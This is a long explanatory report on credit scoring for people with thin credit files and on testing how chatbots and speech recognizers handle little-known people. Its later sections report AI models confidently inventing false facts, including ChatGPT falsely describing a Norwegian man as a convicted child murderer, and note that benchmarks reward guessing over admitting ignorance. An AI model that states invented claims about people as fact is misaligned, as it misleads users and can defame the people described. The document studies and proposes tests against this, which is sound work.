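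Ordinary credit records can also act as stand-ins for race, though Fuster and colleagues thought this explained the smaller part of the racial disparity they found in mortgage predictions. Added data supplies many more possible stand-ins, and the effect is likely to be strongest for people with sparse records, who have little payment history of their own to be scored on. In Mexico, for example, the credit bureau's score for people without a credit history is based partly on facts about where they live.

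### Records that belong to someone else

A credit account names the person who owes the money, but a supermarket can't tell who is using a loyalty card. Lee and Yang note that members of a household may share one. They aren't very worried, because they compare product categories and the sharing is the same for all of them. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't help a lender scoring one person. A man who applies for a credit card could get a score based on his mother's shopping. Phones and bank accounts can cause the same problem when several people use them.

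Lee and Yang could match the card company's records with the supermarket's by customer number. A lender that buys data from an unrelated company may have to match people by name, address or phone number, and could confuse a father with a son of the same name. Such a mistake matters more in a sparse record. If someone else's late account is added to a file with 20 good accounts, about 5 percent of the accounts in the file are late, compared with a third if the file had only two good accounts.

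Failing to match a person's records also does harm. If half of someone's purchases are recorded under an old phone number, they look like an occasional shopper, and apps make worse predictions for light users.

To estimate how often this happens, a lender can show a random sample of applicants the records it has matched to them and ask which ones aren't theirs. It should report the error rate separately for people with thin files. It can also test whether shopping data predicts repayment less well for people in larger households, which would suggest that household members share cards.

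Credit bureaus also mix people up and split one person's history across files, so the CFPB has to remove fragment files before it counts people. People can ask a bureau for their report and dispute the mistakes, but someone whose score is based partly on supermarket data may not know there is a record to dispute.

### Signals that change when a price or an app changes

A model can also go wrong when nobody is gaming it and every record belongs to the right person. The Kenyan income rule, for example, added 0.625 cents for each call made. If one phone network halved its prices and its customers each made 40 more calls a week, the rule would pay each of them 25 cents more, although their incomes hadn't changed. People on other networks would look poorer by comparison. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a lender could use market prices to estimate in advance how a change in the cost of calls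 would alter behavior.

Shopping data depends on similar decisions. Lee and Yang measure how much customers spent in each of 2,184 product subcategories, and non-alcoholic beer counts as a carbonated drink. If the chain moved it to another category, its buyers would seem to have changed their habits overnight. A delivery app that raised its fees could turn regular customers into occasional ones, which could also change their scores.

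A change of this kind may partly explain why device traces added so much more to the AUC in Chioda and colleagues' later slides than in their 2024 paper, though the researchers also changed the sample and the measure of default. The loans Zhao and Cochran studied all predate the pandemic, so their results come from a fairly calm period.

A lender may take a year to notice a problem like this from defaults alone, since it has to wait for people to miss payments. It can notice sooner by comparing each input's average among this month's applicants with its average in the training data, separately for each phone network, app version or store. If one network's customers suddenly make twice as many calls, the lender can stop using that input until it knows why.

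Ordinary credit records also change in meaning, but usually more slowly, because a payment 90 days late is much the same event from one year to the next. However, *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* criticizes conventional scores for relying on static, outdated data. Newer data fixes that but needs regular checks. A lender that can't afford those checks should choose inputs that don't depend on one company's prices or software, such as a bank balance rather than a count of calls or delivery orders.

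## Checking whether new borrowers end up better off

Even if a lender chooses stable data, approves more people with thin files and makes sure that no group loses out, some new borrowers may still end up worse off than if it had refused them. A car loan helps the renter if she can get to a better job and keep up the payments, but it harms her if the payments make her fall behind on her rent.

### What to measure, and against whom

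To find out which has happened, a lender or researcher should follow new borrowers for at least a year and record:

- default on any debt, because someone can keep up a new loan by missing payments on an old one
- total debt, because a loan to pay off credit cards doesn't help much if the card balances grow back
- credit score, including whether the person has one at all
- income and employment
- distress, such as stress, depression or going without food

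These figures mean little unless borrowers are compared with similar people who got no loan. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants with thin files, choosing those with the steadiest jobs. A year later, 90 percent of its borrowers have a job, compared with 70 percent of the people it refused. If 92 percent of the borrowers would have had a job without a loan, the loans still reduced the number of people in work by ten.

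People also decide for themselves whether to seek loans. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, point out that those who do may be unusually enterprising, which makes loans look more helpful than they are. Other people borrow because they expect trouble, which makes loans look less helpful than they are.

Researchers can solve both problems with a lottery like the ones lenders use to learn how refused applicants would repay. Without a lottery, they can compare people who scored just above a lender's cutoff with people who scored just below it. Someone with a score of 834 is much like someone with 833, except that only the first can borrow.

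### A second look in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200 percent. For two months in 2004, loan officers sorted the new applicants they rejected into hopeless and borderline cases. A computer then randomly picked 325 of the 787 borderline applicants for the officers to approve. The officers had a financial incentive to be careful, and they lent to only 53 percent of the 325. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had picked with everyone it hadn't, because the officers' judgment would have biased a comparison that counted only actual borrowers. Since about half of those picked got a loan, the effect on people who got one is about twice the difference between the groups.

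A survey firm reached 626 of the households six to twelve months later, after the loans had come due. Applicants the computer had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month and 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line, though the poverty result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Their mental health was somewhat worse on average, and the harm was clearest among women. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, notes that symptoms of depression fell among men even though their stress rose.

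The employment result looks too large. The median loan was $127, and every applicant had a confirmed job when they applied. Doubling the 11 points implies the loan saved the job of more than one borrower in five. When surveyors asked whether people had left a job since applying, the groups differed by only 2.8 points. The loans probably helped some people stay in work, perhaps by paying for transport, but fewer than the main estimate suggests.

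Credit bureau records, which covered a longer period, showed that applicants the computer had picked were 7.6 percentage points more likely to have a credit score after about a year and 6.7 points more likely after two. Among people with a score, the two groups' scores were about the same, so there was no sign that the loans had led to a debt spiral. These records are also more reliable than survey answers about debt, since half of the people who had borrowed from this lender in the past year told the surveyors they hadn't borrowed at all. But only about one applicant in ten lacked a score, so the trial is mostly evidence about people with weak records.

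### Instant loans in Nigeria

In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues tested much smaller loans on people closer to having no credit file. They worked with a Nigerian lender that scores applicants on how they use their phones and requires a bank account but no borrowing history. Of 46,937 new applicants, a random half were approved automatically, whatever their score. First loans averaged $15 and were typically due in 28 days.

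The researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants about three months later. Among people whom the lender would normally have refused, automatic approval raised borrowing from this lender by an average of $30. It also improved a measure of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of about 61 percent of it. Most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression. Approval had no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with an emergency, and the results rule out large effects in either direction. Offering people a bigger loan made no difference. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), reports the same findings.

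The gain in well-being is surprisingly large for the amount borrowed. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash transfers averaging $956 improved mental health by 0.105 standard deviations. The approved applicants borrowed an extra $86, which they had to repay, with both amounts adjusted for local prices. The researchers suggest that getting money when people need it matters more than the amount, and that people may feel safer knowing they can borrow again.

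Both explanations are plausible, but there is reason for caution. The analysis covers only 3.4 percent of the applicants, drawn from those who replied to a text message inviting them to take part. When the researchers called, 23 percent of borrowers had defaulted at least once and 46 percent of the money had not yet been repaid, so the survey partly measures how people felt before the full amount was due.

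### Just above and below a cutoff in Malawi and Kenya

In Malawi, the phone company Airtel offers loans of about $1.40 to customers whose mobile money records earn them a score of 834 or more. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2023) compares customers just above and just below that score. Of those just above it, 34 percent borrowed within nine months. Among those just below it, 55 percent were satisfied with their financial well-being, and the share just above it was 12 percentage points higher. Access to the loans had no clear effect on savings, other debts or a broader index of financial security.

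If the 12-point gain came entirely from the third of eligible people who borrowed, the loans would have raised their satisfaction by about 35 points, which is hard to believe when they borrowed less than $6 each on average. Some of the gain may have come from people who never borrowed but liked knowing they could, and some may be chance.

*Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) applies the same method to M-Shwari, a popular phone loan in Kenya, using a survey of 4,136 people at least 18 months after they had opened an account. Nearly 90 percent had recently suffered a setback such as an illness, a theft or a lost job. Just below the cutoff, about 68 percent of households had cut back on something as a result, and the figure was 6.3 points lower among those just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from almost zero to about 12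 points. There was no significant effect on savings or assets. Some people below the cutoff had become eligible by the time of the survey, so the results probably understate the loans' benefits.

Averages like these can hide people who lost money. In Malawi, borrowers repaid only 38 percent of loans on time. Someone who borrowed 1,000 kwacha owed 1,100 after 15 days, 1,225 as soon as the loan was late, and 1,325 after another 15 days. Airtel's published late fee was 2.5 percent, but it charged 12.5 percent and then another 10 percent. About a fifth of late borrowers repaid within a day, which suggests they had the money but missed the deadline.

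Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether information would help by giving randomly chosen customers a 15-minute automated phone lesson on the loan's costs, using the terms Airtel had published. These customers understood the terms better, but they also borrowed more, and the share who had ever defaulted rose from 19.7 to 21.3 percent. Some people may have expected the loans to cost more than the lesson said. Clear terms are worth having, but a lender that wants to protect first-time borrowers would probably help them more by dropping late fees.

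*The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a review by the nonprofit research group Innovations for Poverty Action, describes the same split. Most trials found no effect on people's finances and some improvement in well-being, while other research documents debt stress, overcharging and abusive debt collection. Lenders that let researchers study them may also treat borrowers better than other lenders do.

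### Worse results for US online borrowers

The least encouraging evidence comes from the United States. In *Fintech Borrowers*, Di Maggio and Yao (2020) used credit bureau data on 3.8 million personal loans from 2012 to 2017 to compare people who borrowed from online lenders with similar people who borrowed from banks and other traditional lenders. They followed both groups for 15 months.

Online borrowers were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on the loan, a large difference given that the average rate was 1.4 percent. For people with less than four years of credit history, the gap was 5.8 points, though it could plausibly be from about 3 to 9. Online lenders also charged these borrowers 5.4 points more interest than traditional lenders.

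The table covers a matched sample of borrowers. Each figure is the change in the online borrowers' position since they took out the loan, minus the change for the other borrowers.

| Quarter after the loan | Credit score | Total debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.4 points | −$3,212 |
| 2 | +3.4 points | +$3,007 |
| 3 | +0.8 points | +$4,347 |
| 4 | −0.9 points | +$5,355 |
| 5 | −2.8 points | +$6,058 |

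Many people seem to have paid off credit cards with the loan and then run the balances up again. By the fifth quarter, online borrowers were also nearly 7 percentage points more likely to be behind on some account. The pattern was strongest among people with little credit history.

Di Maggio and Yao matched borrowers on income, credit history, location and other facts, but they couldn't see why each person had gone to an online lender. Someone a bank has just turned down may be in trouble that the credit file doesn't show yet. Di Maggio's later study of one online lender, Upstart, had more favorable results.

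The results are also weak evidence about alternative data, because the online lenders seem to have relied heavily on ordinary credit reports, whatever they advertised. Credit score and loan size alone explained 44 percent of the variation in their interest rates, compared with 2 percent for traditional lenders.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Typical loan | Annual interest or fees | Compared with | Follow-up |
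|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlan and Zinman, South Africa | $127 | 200% | No loan from this lender | 6–12 months (credit records up to 27) |
| Björkegren and colleagues, Nigeria | $15 | 195–287% | No loan from this lender | 3 months |
| Brailovskaya and colleagues, Malawi | $1.40 | About 240%, plus late fees | No access to the loan | 3–9 months |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, Kenya | $5 | About 90% | No access at first | 18–24 months |
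| Di Maggio and Yao, United States | $12,000 | About 16% | A traditional lender's loan | 15 months |

Loan size is a more likely explanation for the pattern than price, since the cheapest loans had the worst results. A $15 loan is too small to do much lasting good or harm to someone's finances, unlike a $12,000 loan. The American borrowers also had more than 20 credit accounts on average, so a new loan gave them room to run up other debts again, whereas most people in the African studies had few other places to borrow.

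The African studies compare getting a loan with being refused one, while the American study compares an online loan with a bank loan. An online loan could be worse than a bank loan and still better than no loan. Di Maggio and Yao come closest to testing this in their comparison of people who had lost their jobs. Those who got an online loan fell behind on payments more often than those who didn't, but they ended up with less total debt.

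The results can also depend on when researchers check. After three months, the American borrowers had higher scores and less debt, and researchers who stopped there would have called the loans a success. The Nigerian survey ended at about three months, though that was long enough for several 28-day loans. The South African credit records are the best evidence that harm doesn't always appear later.

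Newer research hasn't settled the question. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported on a study in which people approved for digital loans visited 9.4 percent more cities, sent 27 percent more texts and spent 15 percent more per transaction. It may be the same study as *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, which uses phone data from a Kenyan lender that approves some applications at random. People could be traveling and spending more because they are better off, or just because they are spending the borrowed money. Texting is an especially doubtful sign, because the income rule in the Nairobi gaming experiment counted it against people.

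CGAP's *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (2026) reviews 405 studies of lending to low-income people and calls such credit "neither a miracle nor a failure". CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion, finds gains among people who have run a business before and control how they spend the loan. It finds harm concentrated among very poor people who borrow repeatedly for everyday spending, first-time entrepreneurs with large loans, and people who face frequent setbacks but have rigid repayment terms. None of these groups is defined by having little credit history, so a lender can't tell from the credit record alone whether a loan is likely to help.

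### What a first default costs

A default does more damage to a thin file than to a thick one. The earlier lender with a 10 percent cutoff puts every applicant's risk of default at 12 percent because it can't tell those with a 4 percent risk from those with a 20 percent risk. If one of these applicants gets a loan somewhere and repays it, the lender's estimate for her falls only to 11.3 percent, because most risky people repay too. If she defaults, it rises to 17.3 percent, because a risky person is five times as likely to default as a safe one.

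She needs three repaid loans to get below the cutoff, or twelve if she has defaulted once. Someone who has repaid 20 loans and then defaults once can still borrow, because their estimated risk rises from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which is still below the cutoff. Real scores also depend on how long ago a default happened.

If every lender already refuses people with no credit file, a new borrower who defaults doesn't lose any approvals at first. The default starts to hurt her chances when lenders begin accepting people without files based on their rent or bank data, because those lenders will see the default in hers. A landlord who checks her file will also see the default instead of an empty file.

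Whether new borrowers end up better off depends heavily on whether the lender reports defaults. M-Shwari reports borrowers to a credit bureau after 120 days without payment. Airtel threatened to report defaulters in Malawi but had not done so as of January 2023, and they lost only the right to borrow from it again. A lender that makes small exploratory loans could report only on-time payments on them, as some landlords do with rent. Other lenders would lose some information, but a default on one of these loans wouldn't become the main fact in the borrower's file.

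Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* describes a test of repayment plans for people who had defaulted on digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa. The plans helped people settle their debts and borrow again, though reminders alone may account for up to 69 percent of the effect on settlement. Borrowers were no better off in other ways, and the notices offering the plans may have added to their stress.

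## Testing what a language model says about little-known people

A borrower with a default on her credit file can at least ask for the file and see the entry. A false statement from a chatbot is harder to trace, because the system composes a new answer each time somebody asks. If a landlord types the renter's name into one, he may get accurate facts, a message that it has no information, or an invented life story. The outcome depends partly on how much text about her the model learned from, and partly on how its makers trained it to respond when there was little. (How well such a system serves her when she is the one asking is a separate matter.)

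### Errors rise as documents get scarcer

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and the result is called a base model. Further training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how rarity in the pretraining text affects answers. For each factual question, the researchers used software to identify the people and things named in the question and its answer, then counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the same ones. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the text.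 *CoLoTa* (2025), a set of reasoning questions about little-known subjects, describes this evidence as causal as well as correlational, which would mean that rarity itself lowers accuracy.

The counting software has to match a name to a known person or thing, so the study probably included few people who appear in no reference work. A village doctor would probably fare worse than the people it included, but that is an extrapolation.

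### What the facts seen once reveal

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models make factual errors even if every training document is true. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked a leading model for his own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. A model can work out the plural of an unfamiliar word from other words, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's.

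Suppose the pretraining text contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, all correct. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, but 2,000 of the mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. We can estimate how often the next mention will be of someone new by removing one of the 10,000 at random and treating it as the next one. The chance that it was the only mention of that person's birthday is 2,000 in 10,000, so about 20 percent of new mentions should be of people whose birthdays aren't in the pretraining text. Alan Turing devised this method of estimating how much a sample has missed.

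Pretraining pushes a base model to produce the same mix of statements as the text it learned from, so about a fifth of the birthdays it writes will also be for people whose dates it never saw. For each of these people, it has to guess one of 365 days. In 10,000 new birthday statements, about 2,000 would be guesses, and only five or six of those would be right. The base model's error rate on birthdays would therefore be at least roughly 20 percent.

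The number of people mentioned once, 2,000, helps estimate how many other people are missing from the model's training data. The model won't necessarily get those 2,000 people's dates wrong, since its training data included them.

To hold with at least 99 percent probability, Kalai and colleagues' theorem subtracts from the 20 percent once-seen share an allowance for chance of (35 + 6 ln N) / √N, where N is the number of mentions. It also subtracts about half a percentage point because there are only 364 wrong dates to choose from. The table keeps the once-seen share at 20 percent and varies the amount of text.

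| Birthday mentions | Seen once | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 90 points | None |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

So 20 percent is the rate to expect in the small example, but the theorem guarantees nothing there.

The theorem also assumes that the base model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true, as a good weather forecaster's do. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. The theorem further assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. These assumptions favor the model, so Kalai and colleagues expect more mistakes with real text.

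The assumption that facts have no pattern matters most for people. A doctor's birthday follows no pattern, but her name is a clue to her country and first language, so a model can often guess those correctly without having read anything about her. This is like shrinkage in credit scoring, except that the lender knows the score is an estimate, while a chatbot may state as fact that she studied medicine in Oslo.

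Kalai and Vempala published the first version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) works out the limits of that version. A calibrated model's rate of false statements should roughly equal the unseen share, but this guarantee weakens as the training text grows relative to the number of possible statements missing from it, and eventually disappears. The argument is more useful for explaining why models get rare facts wrong than for predicting how often a particular chatbot will make mistakes.

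### What further training and grading can change

The lower limit on hallucination applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" as its response to everything else. Further training can move a chatbot partway toward this, and the researchers blame the way models are graded for the guessing that remains.

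Suppose two chatbots have learned the same birthdays. Each is asked 10,000 birthday questions, including 2,000 about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. The first declines to answer those 2,000, and the second guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the second chatbot scores about five points higher but makes about 1,995 false statements. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer that trains its model to do well on these tests is rewarding it for guessing.

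They propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gains 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. At a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90 percent. Under this rule, the second chatbot would lose almost 18,000 points on the same 2,000 questions.

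Test makers have begun to change their grading. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, released a new version of its main index in which 10 percent of the score depends on factual accuracy and a separate 5 percent on not guessing. The incentive not to guess is fairly weak, because another 10 percent comes from a test that counts only correct answers.

### Telling known names from unknown ones

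A chatbot can decline to guess only if something inside it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In a 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic found internal mechanisms that do this and determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. According to Anthropic, a pathway that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default, and recognizing a name switches it off.

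The researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when the model's default of declining to answer switches off at the wrong moment. For example, a council official's name might appear in 40 sets of meeting minutes, none of which mentions where she grew up. The name may be familiar enough to turn off the default, so the model produces a birthplace with no facts to base it on. The default should stay on for a name the model has never encountered. If this is right, the people most at risk are those with a little data about them, and people with none may be safer.

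Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism and manipulated it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components were active when the model could recall facts about a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, and others when it couldn't. By adjusting these components, the researchers made the model refuse questions about names it recognized and invent details about unknown names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The components seem to disrupt the step that carries facts about a name to the place where the model forms its answer.

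Ferrando and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a base model, but the same components also controlled refusals in the chat version, so further training had apparently put an existing signal to a new use. That is encouraging for developers, who don't have to build a way to detect familiar names from scratch. But recognizing a name doesn't mean the model has learned the particular fact a user wants, and for people with a sparse record, models often do one without the other.

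### A test by bands of prominence

Someone choosing a chatbot can test it much as a lender tests a data source, starting with the population.

1. Group people by how much text about them exists, from those with long encyclopedia entries down to those with one or two web pages. Add a group of invented names, after checking that nobody real has them.
2. Ask the same questions in the same words about everyone, including a birthday and an open "Who is this person?"
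3. Repeat each question in several new conversations. If the answers differ, as Kalai's three birthdays did, the model is probably guessing.
4. Count right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately, and note which wrong answers came with a warning that they might be wrong.

The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* uses a design like this for bacteria. The researchers ask the same questions about names ranging from real species to fictional ones, and record whether a model gives concrete details, hedges, or says it has no information. The invented names are especially useful because any concrete detail about them is false, so the tester doesn't need an answer key.

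Suppose a company tests two chatbots this way and gets the results below, as percentages of answers.

| People asked about | First: right | First: wrong | First: no answer | Second: right | Second: wrong | Second: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 96 | 3 | 1 | 94 | 1 | 5 |
| A few dozen web pages | 50 | 42 | 8 | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| One or two web pages | 10 | 70 | 20 | 6 | 9 | 85 |
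| Invented | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2 | 98 |

Across the three groups of real people, the first chatbot answers correctly 52 percent of the time and the second 47 percent. But when asked about someone with one or two web pages, the first gives a false answer 70 percent of the time and the second 9 percent.

The right answers about private people are hard to find. Test writers usually take their questions from published sources, which leaves out anyone nobody has written about. This resembles the lender's problem of selective labels. The best solution is probably to recruit volunteers and have them mark the model's answers about themselves.

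Accusations of crime or misconduct need a separate count and a much larger sample. If a chatbot accuses none of 300 volunteers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, because the upper end of the 95 percent interval is roughly 3/n when there are no cases in n trials. A chatbot that falsely accuses one person in 10,000 would accuse no one in about 97 out of 100 tests of 300 people, but it would accuse about 100 of every million people its users asked about.

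### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis comes closest to counting guesses separately, though its test covers general facts. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test of 3,000 unpublished questions with open answers, which models answer without tools, so they can't search the web. The firm's "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of these it answered wrongly instead of declining. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4 percent for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

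A rate of 50 percent leaves out the questions the model got right, so it does not mean that half of all answers are false. The firm's overall scores fit a rule that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the approximate results below, for 100 questions, follow from that rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
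| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Someone asking about well-documented subjects might reasonably prefer Opus 5.5. When a model has learned nothing about a person, it has no right answers to give, so only its guessing rate matters. If the guessing rates carried over, Carbon would give about 11 false answers to 100 questions about such a person, and Opus 5.5 would give about 50.

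Guessing rates measured on technical questions may well not carry over to little-known people. If Anthropic's account of how models decline to answer by default is right, a completely unfamiliar name should lead to fewer guesses than a technical question on a familiar subject, and a half-familiar name might lead to more. There seem to be no published guessing rates for private people to test this.

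Developers can make a model guess less without adding much to its knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate can also rise again. In November it was 59 percent for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A company that chose a model partly because it rarely guesses should repeat the test after every upgrade.

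### A Norwegian man and an invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway, has three sons, and has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it gave an entirely false account. It said he had become known through a tragedy in which two boys, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

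Some of the surrounding details were true. Trondheim is his hometown, he has three sons, and the gap between the two invented ages was close to the real gap, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), an Austrian group that campaigns for data protection, filed on his behalf. A neighbor who recognized these details would have more reason to believe the rest. Holmen said he was most afraid that someone could read the answer and think it was true.

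The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it isn't clear how the answer came about. The true details in the answer might mean that the model had learned something about him and, because his name was half-familiar, combined it with a crime story. Some could also be lucky guesses. Trondheim is a fair guess for a man with a Norwegian name because it is one of Norway's largest cities, but guessing the number and sex of his children would take more luck.

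Holmen complained to OpenAI, which sent a standard reply. On March 20, 2025, noyb filed its complaint with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. Under that article, companies must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4 percent of a company's global annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

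OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and acknowledges in its terms that some output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb argues that a disclaimer can't remove a legal duty to be accurate. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since updated, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

Correcting one fact inside a model is difficult. In an earlier complaint from April 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to fix a public figure's date of birth, the same kind of fact as in Kalai's example. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data and could only block it in response to certain prompts. In Holmen's case, training the model on more facts about him could make its answers accurate, but a private person may not want that. The alternative is for the model to give no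 answer. noyb asked for "accurate results" without specifying which he would prefer.

The law is also unsettled. According to *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026), whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Holmen's case looks strong on this point because the answer gave his full name and presented the story as news.

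noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company as the respondent. It argued that the Irish office, where it could find 22 employees, mostly in sales, made no real decisions about the model. The attempt failed. By June 30, 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority, and that is the last development noyb lists. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, the case was still pending.

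### What web search fixes, and people with the same name

After the incident, ChatGPT began searching the web when users asked who someone was, and noyb says it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models depend less on pretraining documents when they can retrieve relevant text while answering. Search is probably the most effective remedy for someone who has a few accurate web pages about them.

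Web search leaves the model itself unchanged, and noyb notes that the false data may still be in it. A company that builds its own tool on the model without search could still get the old answer. According to noyb, ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training by default, so anyone testing it on volunteers should switch that setting off first.

If there are no pages about the renter, a search may return nothing, and the system has to rely on the model's guess or report that it found no information. The search may also return pages about another woman with the same name. If that woman has a fraud conviction, the chatbot could give the landlord a false account of the renter with links to genuine newspaper articles, which would look more convincing than an invented story. Lenders that match records by name also risk confusing people in this way.

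A rare name does not protect a person from mix-ups. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions an earlier case in which a chatbot said a court reporter had committed the crimes he had covered. His name and the crimes appeared in the same articles, so a search that found the right pages could have led to the same error.

Public tests of how often chatbots confuse people who share a name are hard to find, but a company can run its own. It could recruit 50 volunteers who each share a full name with someone better known, and ask the chatbot about each volunteer with search on and off. It would then sort the answers by whether they describe the volunteer, the namesake, or a mix of the two. An answer plainly about the namesake does some harm, but a landlord checking an applicant may notice that the age or city is wrong. A mixed answer is worse because the correct details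 make the mistake harder to notice.

The company should then repeat the questions with the volunteer's town and occupation added. If that removes most of the mix-ups, the company can require users to enter those details before a search. If the system still attributes the namesake's history to the volunteer, the company shouldn't use it to check tenants or job applicants.

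## Testing how generative systems serve users they have little data on

The renter may also be the user. Suppose she asks a chatbot how to get a car loan and mentions that she has never had a credit card. The system can fail her because people like her are rare in its training data, or because it has never dealt with her before and has to guess who she is from one remark. The first problem calls for more data about similar people and the second for more information about her, so a company needs a separate test for each.

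### Invented sentences in transcripts

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If a patient says "I take the white pill at night" and the transcript reads "I take the right pill at night", the rate is one in seven, or 14 percent. Writing "a" for "the" gives the same rate but does no harm, so the rate doesn't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones.

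*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested how often OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper invents text that no one said. The researchers ran it on 13,140 recordings, each about a sentence long, from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a control group. Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in 1.7 percent of the recordings from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the others. About 38 percent of these inventions were harmful, including violent scenes and made-up illnesses. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers found inventions by running each recording twice and looking for differences, so they missed any that came out the same both times.

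The researchers suspected that pauses caused the invented text, since recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech for 41 percent of their length, compared with 15 percent for the control group. Within the aphasia group, though, recordings with invented text had only slightly more time without speech than the others (42.4 versus 40.6 percent). Direct tests give stronger evidence that gaps in speech lead to invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of clips that contained no speech.

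Koenecke and colleagues also gave five rival services the 187 recordings on which Whisper had failed, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but the test could not show whether the rivals invent text on other recordings. *HALAS* (2026), a hand-labeled collection of invented text, found it in all seven recent systems it tested. The systems tended to invent the same few phrases, which should make some of the invented text easy to filter out, though automatic detection is still unreliable.

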